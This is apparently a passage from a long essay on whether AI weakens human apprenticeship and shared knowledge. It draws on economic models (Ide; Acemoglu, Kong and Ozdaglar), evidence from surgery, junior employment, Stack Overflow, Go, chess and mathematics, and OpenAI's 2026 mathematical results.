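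There are as many novices as experts, and each project needs more than one novice, so some experts have none to train. If each project needs two, the better half of the experts train the entire next generation, and its least skilled member becomes as good as today's median expert. Skill keeps rising because the best experts' methods spread, even though nobody discovers anything new.

Each generation's output is s^θ times that of the one before, where s is the number of novices per active expert and θ measures how much better the best experts are than the rest. Ide sets θ at 0.5, which fits the spread of earnings in the United States. With this value, output grows by 41 per cent per generation if each expert trains two novices, but by only 22 per cent if each trains 1.5. A generation here is the time it takes novices to become experts, which may be much shorter than the gap between parents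 and children.

When machines take over more of the routine tasks, output rises at once, because the machines do those tasks better and the novices whom the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who can now run projects too. But novices learn less from weaker experts, and later teach less to their own novices. In one of Ide's illustrations, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2, and machines are twice as productive as novices. By his formula, output is immediately 68 per cent higher than it would have been without the change. The gain shrinks to 41 per cent after one generation and 19 per cent after two, and is gone after three.

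A smaller example with invented numbers shows why. Four senior lawyers each have time for one case a year. The best does work worth $100,000, the second $40,000 and the other two $10,000 each. Each case needs two novices and there are only four, so the two best lawyers hire all of them and produce work worth $140,000. The novices become as good as the lawyers they worked for, so the next generation has two lawyers as good as the best was and two as good as the second. The top two then produce work worth $200,000.

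Now suppose free software can replace one of the two novices on each case, and does the job very slightly better. Each senior lawyer hires one novice, and together they produce about $160,000. But the next generation has the same mix of skills as this one, so it also produces about $160,000. That is $40,000 less than it would have produced without the software, even though all four novices had jobs either way.

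The novice who loses her place with the best lawyer may end up with one of the weakest, and produce $90,000 a year less once she is senior. She would pay to keep her place, since the software is only slightly better than she is, but she has no savings, can't borrow and may already be working for almost nothing. Ide finds that if people give enough weight to future income, automation of this kind lowers welfare overall, even though every expert who adopts it gains.

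In Ide's model, novices are as keen to learn as ever but fewer of them can learn from the best, whereas in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model people choose to learn less. Henrich's model has no limit on access to the best, because any number of people can copy the most skilled person.

### How much the model can tell us

The 2025 version of Ide's paper estimated that automating entry-level work with AI could lower long-run growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. It emphasized young people who missed out on learning at work. The April 2026 version puts more weight on who teaches them, and replaces the forecast with a calculation of how far the number of novices per expert would have to fall to cancel out AI's benefits within one generation.

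The larger the benefits of AI, the more training would have to be lost to cancel them. If AI raises output by 1.18 per cent, a figure Ide derives from a projection by Daron Acemoglu, a 2.3 per cent fall in training is enough. If AI raises output by 11.67 per cent, which he derives from a projection by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, the fall has to be about 20 per cent. The calculation is not a forecast that any such loss will happen, and Ide left it out of the main text when he revised the paper in June.

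In the same model, software could also raise the next generation's output. If it saved the two best lawyers enough time for each to run two cases a year, each would still train two novices, and the next generation would produce twice as much as without the software. Ide calls this a scale effect, and expects it to be weak when machines are only slightly better than novices or when supervising people takes up most of an expert's time. New technology can also create junior work. Spreadsheets replaced the arithmetic that clerks used to do, but gave junior analysts formulas to audit.

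The assumption that novices become exactly as good as their mentors is plainly too strong. Ide considers a variant in which an expert with fewer novices can give each of them more attention, which offsets some of the loss. In another variant, certain tasks teach nothing, and automating them does no harm. For example, a junior lawyer who has read 50 contracts may learn little from the next 500. If so, a firm that still hired junior lawyers could automate most of the reading and keep most of the training.

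### When training stops being worthwhile

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) examines one expert training one novice. The novice can't pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the expert stretches the training out and profits from the novice's work in the meantime. AI makes that routine work less valuable, which gives the expert less reason to train the novice, but it may also make fully trained people more productive, which would give the expert more reason. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that these two effects compete.

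Their main result depends on how much more a fully trained graduate produces than a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the graduate produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a graduate produces 1 unit a year and a novice can leave at any time and earn whatever she has learned to produce. If she has T years of unpaid training left and people discount future income at rate r, she will do better by leaving once her current output exceeds e^(−rT). The expert therefore teaches her enough to produce that much at the start and the rest gradually. Her work during training is worth T × e^(−rT) to the expert, which is highest when T = 1/r. If r is 10 per cent, training lasts ten years,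 and at the start she can produce 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of a graduate's output.

AI that produces less than 37 per cent of a graduate's output doesn't change this plan. If AI produces 80 per cent, a novice is useful only once she can do at least that much, so the expert has to teach her most of the job before getting anything back. She then has so little left to learn that she stays for only about two years. The value of her work falls from 3.7 years of a graduate's output to 1.8, and an expert won't take her on if teaching her costs more than that. These figures leave out any increase in what graduates can do with AI, which could bring AI's output back down relative to theirs.

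In Ide's model, every novice finds an expert to learn from, though some find a worse one. In Garicano and Rayo's model, experts may stop training anyone. Neither model shows how close any real profession is to the point where training stops, and a graduate's advantage over AI is hard to measure in a job that is mostly judgement.

### Surgeons and robots

In open surgery, a surgeon needs other people's hands, and trainees do more of the operation as they improve. A surgical robot lets the surgeon control all the instruments from a console, so trainees have less to do. In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2018) compared the two kinds of surgery at five sites over two years, and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other leading American teaching hospitals. Trainees learned open surgery well in the usual way, but had a greatly reduced role in robotic operations. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees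 in robotic surgery got "ten to twenty times less practice".

Beane wrote in The Conversation that only a minority of trainees found effective alternatives. Those who did tended to specialise early, rehearse away from patients and operate with less supervision than the profession's norms allowed. He called this shadow learning, because they did it out of sight and their superiors tolerated it for its results. Determined people can sometimes make up for a failing apprenticeship, but most of these trainees did not, even though they were already a highly selected group.

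The trainees kept their posts but lost the part of the job that taught them to operate, even though the robots weren't replacing surgeons or making decisions. Ide's model leaves out an effect close to this one, because it assumes that novices learn everything their mentor knows as long as they have a job with one. Beane studied how trainees learned, but did not follow them through their careers to find out whether they became worse surgeons than their teachers.

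### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence on junior jobs comes from the records of the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

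Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work.

Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. Remote work is another possible cause, because juniors who are hard to supervise are less worth hiring. The gap also remains after controlling for remote work, but if remote work did turn out to be the cause, there would still be reason to worry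 about apprenticeship. Ide cites a study of a large American firm in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

Other facts make AI's role less certain. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Employment in more and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

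Studies using other data have produced conflicting results. Ide cites one in which American firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to firms that did not, with no effect on senior staff. Another found gains in employment and pay for younger American workers, and a Danish study found that chatbots had spread widely with little measurable effect on average earnings. AI is a plausible cause of some of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody has established how much.

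The decline in junior jobs does not measure lost knowledge, even if AI caused all of it. The payroll records don't show what the missing workers are doing instead. Some may be learning from experts in less exposed occupations, or at smaller firms that could not previously attract them. Ide points to Spanish evidence that young people who happened to start at larger firms earned more for years afterward, apparently in part because they learned more there. First jobs therefore probably affect what people learn, but to detect a loss of knowledge, researchers would have to test successive groups of practitioners after the same number of years at work. The ADP data cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release, which is unlikely to be long enough for a lawyer hired in 2022 to have become a partner.

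The evidence also concerns professional judgement more than theories. But research students are apprentices too, and if their supervisors gave routine calculations to AI and took on fewer students, mathematics or physics could lose knowledge in the same way.

### Paying for training or requiring it

Ide suggests that where automation weakens training, governments could tax or limit some uses of entry-level automation, subsidise junior posts that offer good mentors, or fund programmes like medical residencies. In his model, every novice already has a job, so subsidies need to keep novices working with the best experts rather than support all junior jobs.

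Subsidizing training is difficult for the same reason that private contracts fail. A government can count trainees, but it can't easily verify how much a senior lawyer has taught them. A firm could claim the subsidy, let software do the work and leave the trainee watching, much as the surgical trainees did. A tax on automation is easier to collect, but it would also fall on tools that replace tasks nobody learns from and on tools that let the best experts train more people.

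Rules could instead require practice itself, for instance a minimum number of operations for each trainee, with an examiner watching some of them. This would work best where an examiner can see competence directly, as in surgery. It would be harder to do for a lawyer's sense of which clauses are dangerous. But a firm could give a trainee contracts that partners had already checked for such clauses, let her search them without software, and have a partner go through what she missed. Clients won't pay for those hours, so the firm would have to pay for them or find someone else to.

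## Why private choices can run down shared knowledge

When a law firm pays for a trainee to learn by searching contracts without software, whichever firm hires her next gets part of the benefit. Other kinds of learning benefit many more people who didn't pay for them. Suppose a programmer spends a day finding out why a new version of a database loses records. She gets a working program, and if she posts the explanation online, a thousand other programmers may each save a day without paying her. This benefit to others is a learning externality.

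The fifth premise is that neither private incentives nor curiosity corrects the loss of understanding. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) contains the most developed argument about incentives. It shows mathematically how accurate AI could make shared knowledge vanish even when everyone behaves sensibly.

### Two kinds of knowledge

A good decision in this model needs both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease progresses or how bonds differ from shares, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's retirement plans, concerns one case. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who has more of the other. A precise list of symptoms is little use to a doctor who doesn't know which diseases cause them, and in the model, context-specific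 knowledge has no value at all without general knowledge.

People acquire general knowledge and knowledge about a particular case through the same effort. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. Only what she learns about the patient helps her with the decision in front of her, so only that gives her a reason to make the effort. AI offers accurate advice about the individual case but, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

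The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely a community knows something that keeps changing, such as the best treatment for an evolving disease. (Formally, X is 1 divided by the variance of the community's error.) It changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

X is the current stock of general knowledge and X′ is the stock next period. e is the effort each person puts in, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, so λIe is the flow of new general knowledge. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate.

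Suppose Σ² is 0.1. A flow of 2 keeps X at about 3.58, because 1/5.58 + 0.1 ≈ 1/3.58. In the model, a judgement is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. At this level of X, people's general judgements are right 94 per cent of the time. If the flow halves to 1, X settles at about 2.70 and they are right 90 per cent of the time. If people stop learning altogether, X falls from 3.58 to about 0.78 in ten periods, and by then their judgements are right 62 per cent of the time.

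### How falling effort feeds on itself

That example fixes the amount of effort, but people in the model choose it. They investigate their own case until a little more work would no longer improve their chance of a good decision enough to justify the effort. More accurate AI lowers effort because the advice is already nearly right, so investigating adds less. A smaller stock of general knowledge also lowers effort, because the details of a case are less useful to someone who is likely to misinterpret them. AI therefore reduces effort, which reduces the stock of general knowledge, which reduces effort further.

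Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the elasticity is 6, and ignore diminishing returns to a person's own effort. X starts at 3.58 with a flow of 2. If AI cuts the reward for effort by 10 per cent, the flow drops to 1.06 (2 × 0.9⁶). That flow would sustain an X of about 2.8, but the lower stock discourages people further and X settles at about 2.2. If AI cuts the reward by 20 per cent, the flow drops to 0.52, which would sustain an X of about 2.0, but X falls to about 1.4 after ten periods and keeps falling towards zero.

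Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a small stock of shared knowledge shrinks to nothing only if the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is above 4. When the stock is already small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter, and cuts the reward for effort by about 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little.

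Knowledge collapse therefore requires an elasticity above 4 and either very accurate AI or a stock of general knowledge that is already low. At such an elasticity, once AI accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge vanishes regardless of the initial stock. Below the threshold, it survives only if the initial stock is above a tipping point, which rises as AI becomes more accurate. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge always settles above zero, but at a lower level the more accurate AI is.

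An elasticity above 4 is high. It means that a 10 per cent fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third. Economists who study how working hours respond to pay usually estimate elasticities below 1. Study may respond more strongly because an hour of study is easier to skip than an hour of work, but nobody has measured the elasticity that matters here. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the pivotal unknown. They expect it to be low among doctors and lawyers, who have licences and reputations to protect, and higher where nobody monitors the effort. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre that published the model, concludes that in professions with mandatory training AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it.

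Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity by comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times. This would be worth doing, but it wouldn't directly show whether the elasticity is above 4. Their elasticity is the response of effort to AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward. The study would also measure people's reactions over only a few months or years, before professional norms had time to change.

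### When better advice makes people worse off

In this model, AI always helps the person using it at that moment, but it can lower welfare in the long run because each generation inherits less general knowledge. Suppose a decision succeeds only if a person gets both the general question and the details of the case right. Without AI, people get the general question right 94 per cent of the time and the details 70 per cent, so 66 per cent of their decisions succeed. With moderately accurate AI, the figures might be 90 and 80 per cent, and 72 per cent of decisions succeed. With very accurate AI, they might be 62 and 99 per cent, and only 61 per cent succeed. This example leaves out the effort people save by using AI, but Acemoglu and colleagues include it and still find that welfare falls once AI is accurate enough.

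In the model, the AI's advice stays accurate and stops helping people only because they no longer know enough to use it. Kallel and El Louadi propose to test the model by checking whether AI recommendations get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That is sensible to watch, but the equations don't predict it because they treat the AI's accuracy as fixed. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) present a model in which the AI does get worse. Using AI is rational for each person, but AI-generated material degrades later systems, and everyone can end up worse off.

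As one remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues analyse limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random errors to it. If the stock of knowledge is too low, a regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt the stock, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. They judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so a suppression of any finite length does not change that average, however many patients do worse in the meantime.

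Kallel and El Louadi call such a cap politically infeasible, because no developer wants to make its product worse and countries would have to act together. They concede that individual professions could impose one, since several already restrict how their members give advice. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins remarks that humans did not feed themselves by "garbling the food supply to force children to forage". A milder option is to give hints, as the guided tutor in the Turkish school did, which preserved most of the pupils' reason to work without telling them anything false. The model can't represent this option, because accuracy is the only feature of AI advice it includes.

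The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, through public forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But in very large communities, the AI accuracy that people can safely tolerate grows only with the logarithm of I, so each tenfold increase in sharing raises it by about the same small amount. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, doubts that markets will pool this knowledge. He argues that they pay for predictions about individuals and underpay people who check claims, and he wants universities and public bodies to do that work.

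AI could do some of the pooling itself, but whether this helps depends on its design. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to a standard model in which people repeatedly average their opinions with other people's. The AI trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If it updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of circumstances. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. This is again theory, but it suggests that one chatbot for everyone may be a poor substitute for many communities of specialists.

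### People and machines that keep adding knowledge

In the basic model, only ordinary learners produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where AI adds a constant amount to the flow of general knowledge in every period. Kallel and El Louadi object that AI already produces some general knowledge, and give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, but they write as if the model fixed AI's contribution at zero.

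In the earlier example, a constant flow of 0.1, a twentieth of the original, is enough to keep X at about 0.95 even if nobody else ever learns anything. General judgements are then right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent before. More accurate advice still lowers the stock but can no longer destroy it. This is less reassuring for a theoretical heritage, because a discovery raises X whether or not anyone understands it.

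In a further extension, AI improves pooling as well as giving advice. General knowledge still dwindles as AI becomes extremely accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to keep up. In another extension, people learn about their own case as they work, but their contribution to general knowledge grows less than proportionally with their effort. This makes the stock of general knowledge more robust, because people who cut their effort still contribute a fair amount. When the contribution grows with the square root of effort, a small stock shrinks to nothing only if the elasticity is above 8.

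Robbins makes a different objection, that the model leaves out experienced people whose main work is to maintain knowledge and pass it on. Good AI advice doesn't remove their reason to work, because they were never working to get answers for their own cases. Robbins points out that, mathematically, they have the same effect as the constant flow from AI. She compares them to grandmothers, citing the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, whose work suggests that humans evolved long lives partly because older women provided for children who weren't their own. In every population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and remain productive. Robbins proposes paid posts for senior practitioners who would audit and correct what AI systems produce.

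Given the numbers above, a few such people could preserve a good deal of knowledge. But a grandmother in Robbins's sense spent decades learning, and if today's novices stop learning, nobody will replace her. Even if novices' incentives don't affect her effort this year, they affect how many people like her there will be in a generation. Ide's model of experts and novices describes how that number could shrink.

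A shortage of expertise might also correct itself, because people who still understand a subject can charge more. If only a few lawyers could tell when the software had misread a tax law, firms would pay them well and others would have a reason to study. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model excludes this, because nobody in it can sell general knowledge. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) includes something closer to it. AI displaces workers at first, but employers partly return to people as machine-made data lowers the AI's quality. The paper also proposes a different remedy, a tax on AI if the market is competitive. If a few firms dominate, they limit their use of AI too much to protect their data, and the best policy is a subsidy.

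A market correction works only if buyers can tell that something is missing. A company soon notices when its software is losing records, but it may take much longer to notice that nobody can judge whether the software applies a law fairly.

A more important limitation for this argument is how the model treats X, the public stock of knowledge. Everyone absorbs all of X without effort, and X decays only because the world changes, so it could never fall if Σ² were zero. Like Rogers' paradox, the model therefore fits software, medicine or finance much better than geometry. On its assumptions, the Pythagorean theorem would never be lost, even if nobody read the books that contain it. One could reinterpret Σ² as what a society forgets when one generation replaces another, but then it would depend on how people teach, which the model leaves out. The model may also be too optimistic, because real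 learners have to work to absorb existing knowledge, and AI might reduce that effort too.

### Peterson on narrowing

Andrew Peterson had earlier used the term "knowledge collapse" in a different sense, to mean a gradual narrowing of the information available to people (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026, *Narrowing the Horizon*). Language models tend to give the most common answers from their training data, and asking one is easier than going to a library. A student who asks why the Roman Empire fell may get the three most popular explanations and never come across a fourth. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes how this narrowing could reinforce itself, as people influenced by the common answers write the text that trains the next models.

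In the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people learn less because the advice is good. In Peterson's account, they may study as hard as ever, but they all study the same things. This can make a theory harder to criticise, because criticism often depends on knowing an unpopular alternative. The two problems also need different remedies, since adding random errors to AI advice would not bring back neglected ideas.

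Some evidence supports the first step. Peter and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 27 language models whose answers contained a significantly narrower set of claims than basic web searches. For their own study, they collected 92,800 answers from 29 models to questions about the best responses to climate change. They conclude that a model specialised in the subject can help preserve a broader range of ideas, which fits the theoretical case for specialised systems above. They acknowledge that narrower answers aren't always worse, because some of what disappears is false or abusive. These studies measure only what models write, and it would take years to find out whether people who use them end up knowing fewer ideas.

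### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that people contribute less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Kallel and El Louadi report an estimate by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness* (2025) cites an early estimate of only 2.6 per cent. The larger estimate looks closer to what followed, since counts from the site's public database suggest that the monthly number of questions fell by about three-quarters between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

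Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which questions had disappeared in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. They used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33 per cent before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. But the total number of questions probably fell by more than 72 per cent, in which case the number of advanced questions fell too.

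The easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that the site already covered thoroughly. Losing them there is least worrying, because another question about loops adds little and the old answers are still available. People also kept asking about things that were too new for AI to know well. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface, for example, rose from 0.008 to 0.150 per cent. Incentives seem to partly correct the loss, since programmers appear to return to the public forum when a chatbot can't help them.

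It is less clear who will answer them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) followed different kinds of user for a year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly answered questions, the site's closest equivalent to Robbins's grandmothers, posted significantly fewer answers, though askers accepted a larger share of them. They may have had fewer questions to answer. People who had mostly asked questions began answering more, and their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, but askers accepted a smaller share of them than before. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found the overall decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed active. Such a site can keep its standards for years, but it recruits few people to replace its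 experienced contributors.

Wikipedia shows a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which page views and edits fell more for articles whose content overlapped with what ChatGPT could produce. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote that study, so it isn't independent support for their model, but comparing articles within the same site helps to rule out a general loss of interest. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. It blamed generative AI and social media. Because volunteer editors usually start as readers, losing readers could indirectly reduce shared knowledge.

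Kallel and El Louadi warn that the discussion may have moved rather than stopped, with programmers working through the same problems in private chats or on their companies' internal pages. Han and colleagues note that activity did not fall comparably on Reddit, which centres more on social interaction, so people haven't simply left online communities. That is consistent with a loss of public problem-solving, but also with a move to places that researchers can't see.

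Even if the discussion has only moved, it may now benefit others less. Kim and colleagues point out that no community checks a private conversation with an AI, and nobody else can search it later. In the equation, a move from a public forum to company pages lowers I, the number of people who pool what they learn, even if effort stays the same. The AI companies could reverse this by training on those conversations, which would pool the experience of far more programmers than Stack Overflow had. But a chat log often ends when the user's program works, with no record of what fixed it.

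## Human skill and interest where machines are already better

Programmers mostly used Stack Overflow to get a program working, and many stopped once a chatbot could help them faster. Someone who studies a subject out of curiosity also wants to see why the answer is right, so a machine that supplies answers may not discourage them. If enough people study for this reason, curiosity could preserve understanding where private incentives don't, and the fifth premise would be false. Go, chess and mathematics are good test cases because machines already match or beat the best people in these fields.

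### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion of the board game Go. Other programs stronger than any human came out in 2017, and professionals began to study with them.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used the program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and after the move KataGo would have chosen. They subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100 to score the move, so a move that left a 52 per cent chance when KataGo's would have left 55 per cent scored 97.

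The scores had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, a move that started a new sequence scored about 0.6 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, the scores of familiar moves rose by 0.6 points and those of new moves by 1.1, which narrowed the gap to about 0.1 points. These gains are small for a single move, but each player makes 30 moves in the part of the game the researchers studied.

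Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement in professionals' play. Shin and colleagues removed the 40 per cent or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and found that the rest had still improved. Play also improved after move 20, by which point almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Professionals also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. However, a player could have picked up a good habit from the programs without knowing why it works.

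Go teachers used to warn against invading a corner early in the game, because this gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. AI programs did it anyway, professionals copied them, and explanations came later. A player who copies the invasion and then works out the reasons for it understands more than before, while another may only copy it. Both may win more games, so their results don't show which of them understands the move.

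In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, beat a version of the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Researchers had used another program to discover that KataGo could fail to detect the danger to a large group of its stones while an opponent slowly surrounded it. Pelrine understood this weakness well enough to exploit it in new positions.

Just after AlphaGo defeated him, Lee said the loss had made him realise that he must study Go more. He retired in 2019, explaining that even the best human player would now be second to something unbeatable. The professionals who stayed on improved, but Shin and colleagues' data can't show how many young people decided not to start.

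### Chess since Deep Blue

Machines have outplayed top humans for longer in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether top players could learn ideas that no human had taught the machine. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans, and kept those that were missing from human games and that another AI could learn. They then used positions that illustrated each plan as puzzles.

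Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first tried to solve some chess puzzles. They then studied the moves AlphaZero had calculated for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same plans. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its moves and 24 of 52 afterwards. One grandmaster improved from 0 of 12 to 5, another only from 6 of 16 to 7. There was no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles might explain part of the gain. One grandmaster failed to learn a plan that involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn.

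AlphaZero provided moves without reasons, and the grandmasters worked out the reasons themselves. One of them missed a bishop move and wrote afterwards that it was clever because it provoked Black into advancing a pawn that White could later attack. This player then solved two of four new puzzles based on the same plan. Explaining the idea and then using it in new puzzles meets the definition of understanding given at the start. But Schut and colleagues chose some of the strongest players in the world because such players had the best chance of following AlphaZero. If people stopped training grandmasters, nobody would be left who could learn from it this way.

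Chess engines have not destroyed people's interest in chess. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. That figure doesn't measure how engines affected interest, because many accounts are inactive and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many newcomers. Dommaraju Gukesh, another of the four grandmasters, was born nine years after Kasparov's defeat and became world champion at 18.

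That is almost thirty years of evidence, or about one generation. It counts against the idea that people lose interest in a skill once a machine is better at it. But it's a weak test of Russell's fear that learning will decay when society no longer needs it, because society never needed chess. Audiences and sponsors wanted to watch people compete, and they still do, so engines didn't remove the reward for learning to play. Organisers protect that reward by searching players for hidden devices, and websites ban people who secretly consult engines.

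Chess also has clear rules, prizes and a rating that tells players how much they have improved. Someone who spends a year thinking about punishment or free will has none of these. Horse riding, which survived the car as a sport and a hobby for a minority, may be a better guide to what happens when a useful skill becomes unnecessary.

### Thurston on what mathematicians want

Mathematics is a better test than chess because people pursue it both for its uses and for its own sake. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that counting theorems is a poor way to measure their success. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge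 computer calculation. Their proof was controversial, but Thurston thought that most critics accepted the result and still wanted a proof people could understand.

Early in his career, Thurston himself proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than others could absorb them. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, though Thurston believed plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed his own papers, which newcomers found too hard to follow, and his assumption that people mainly wanted answers. They also wanted to understand things for themselves and to get credit for theorems. By 1994, he thought, few people understood the subject as well as its experts once had.

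Thurston behaved differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes explaining his way of thinking to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. This left discoveries for others to make, and the field flourished. He was glad to have avoided presenting "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners to keep it alive". In a 2010 post quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding.

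This is Thurston's own account of his career, and he had a reason to tell it this way. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. They answered in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he had steered the discussion away from honest claims in publications and the need for written proof. They were right that written proof matters, since mathematicians can't safely build on a theorem that nobody has properly proved. But Thurston wasn't asking for lower standards of proof. His account suggests that a correct, published theory can still lose its experts within about twenty years if it is developed too fast and in a form that others can't learn.

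### The AI results of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In August, OpenAI published ten more results in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Experts who read it told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing it properly. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions.

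On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27 per cent. Only about 156 of the groups (42 per cent) came with a complete formal proof that a computer could check. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal versions matched the original problems.

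OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half of the results were published without full verification. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a small number, but it came from OpenAI's own first checks and is weak evidence of how many errors outside specialists will find.

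Two larger results followed. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the formal version matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

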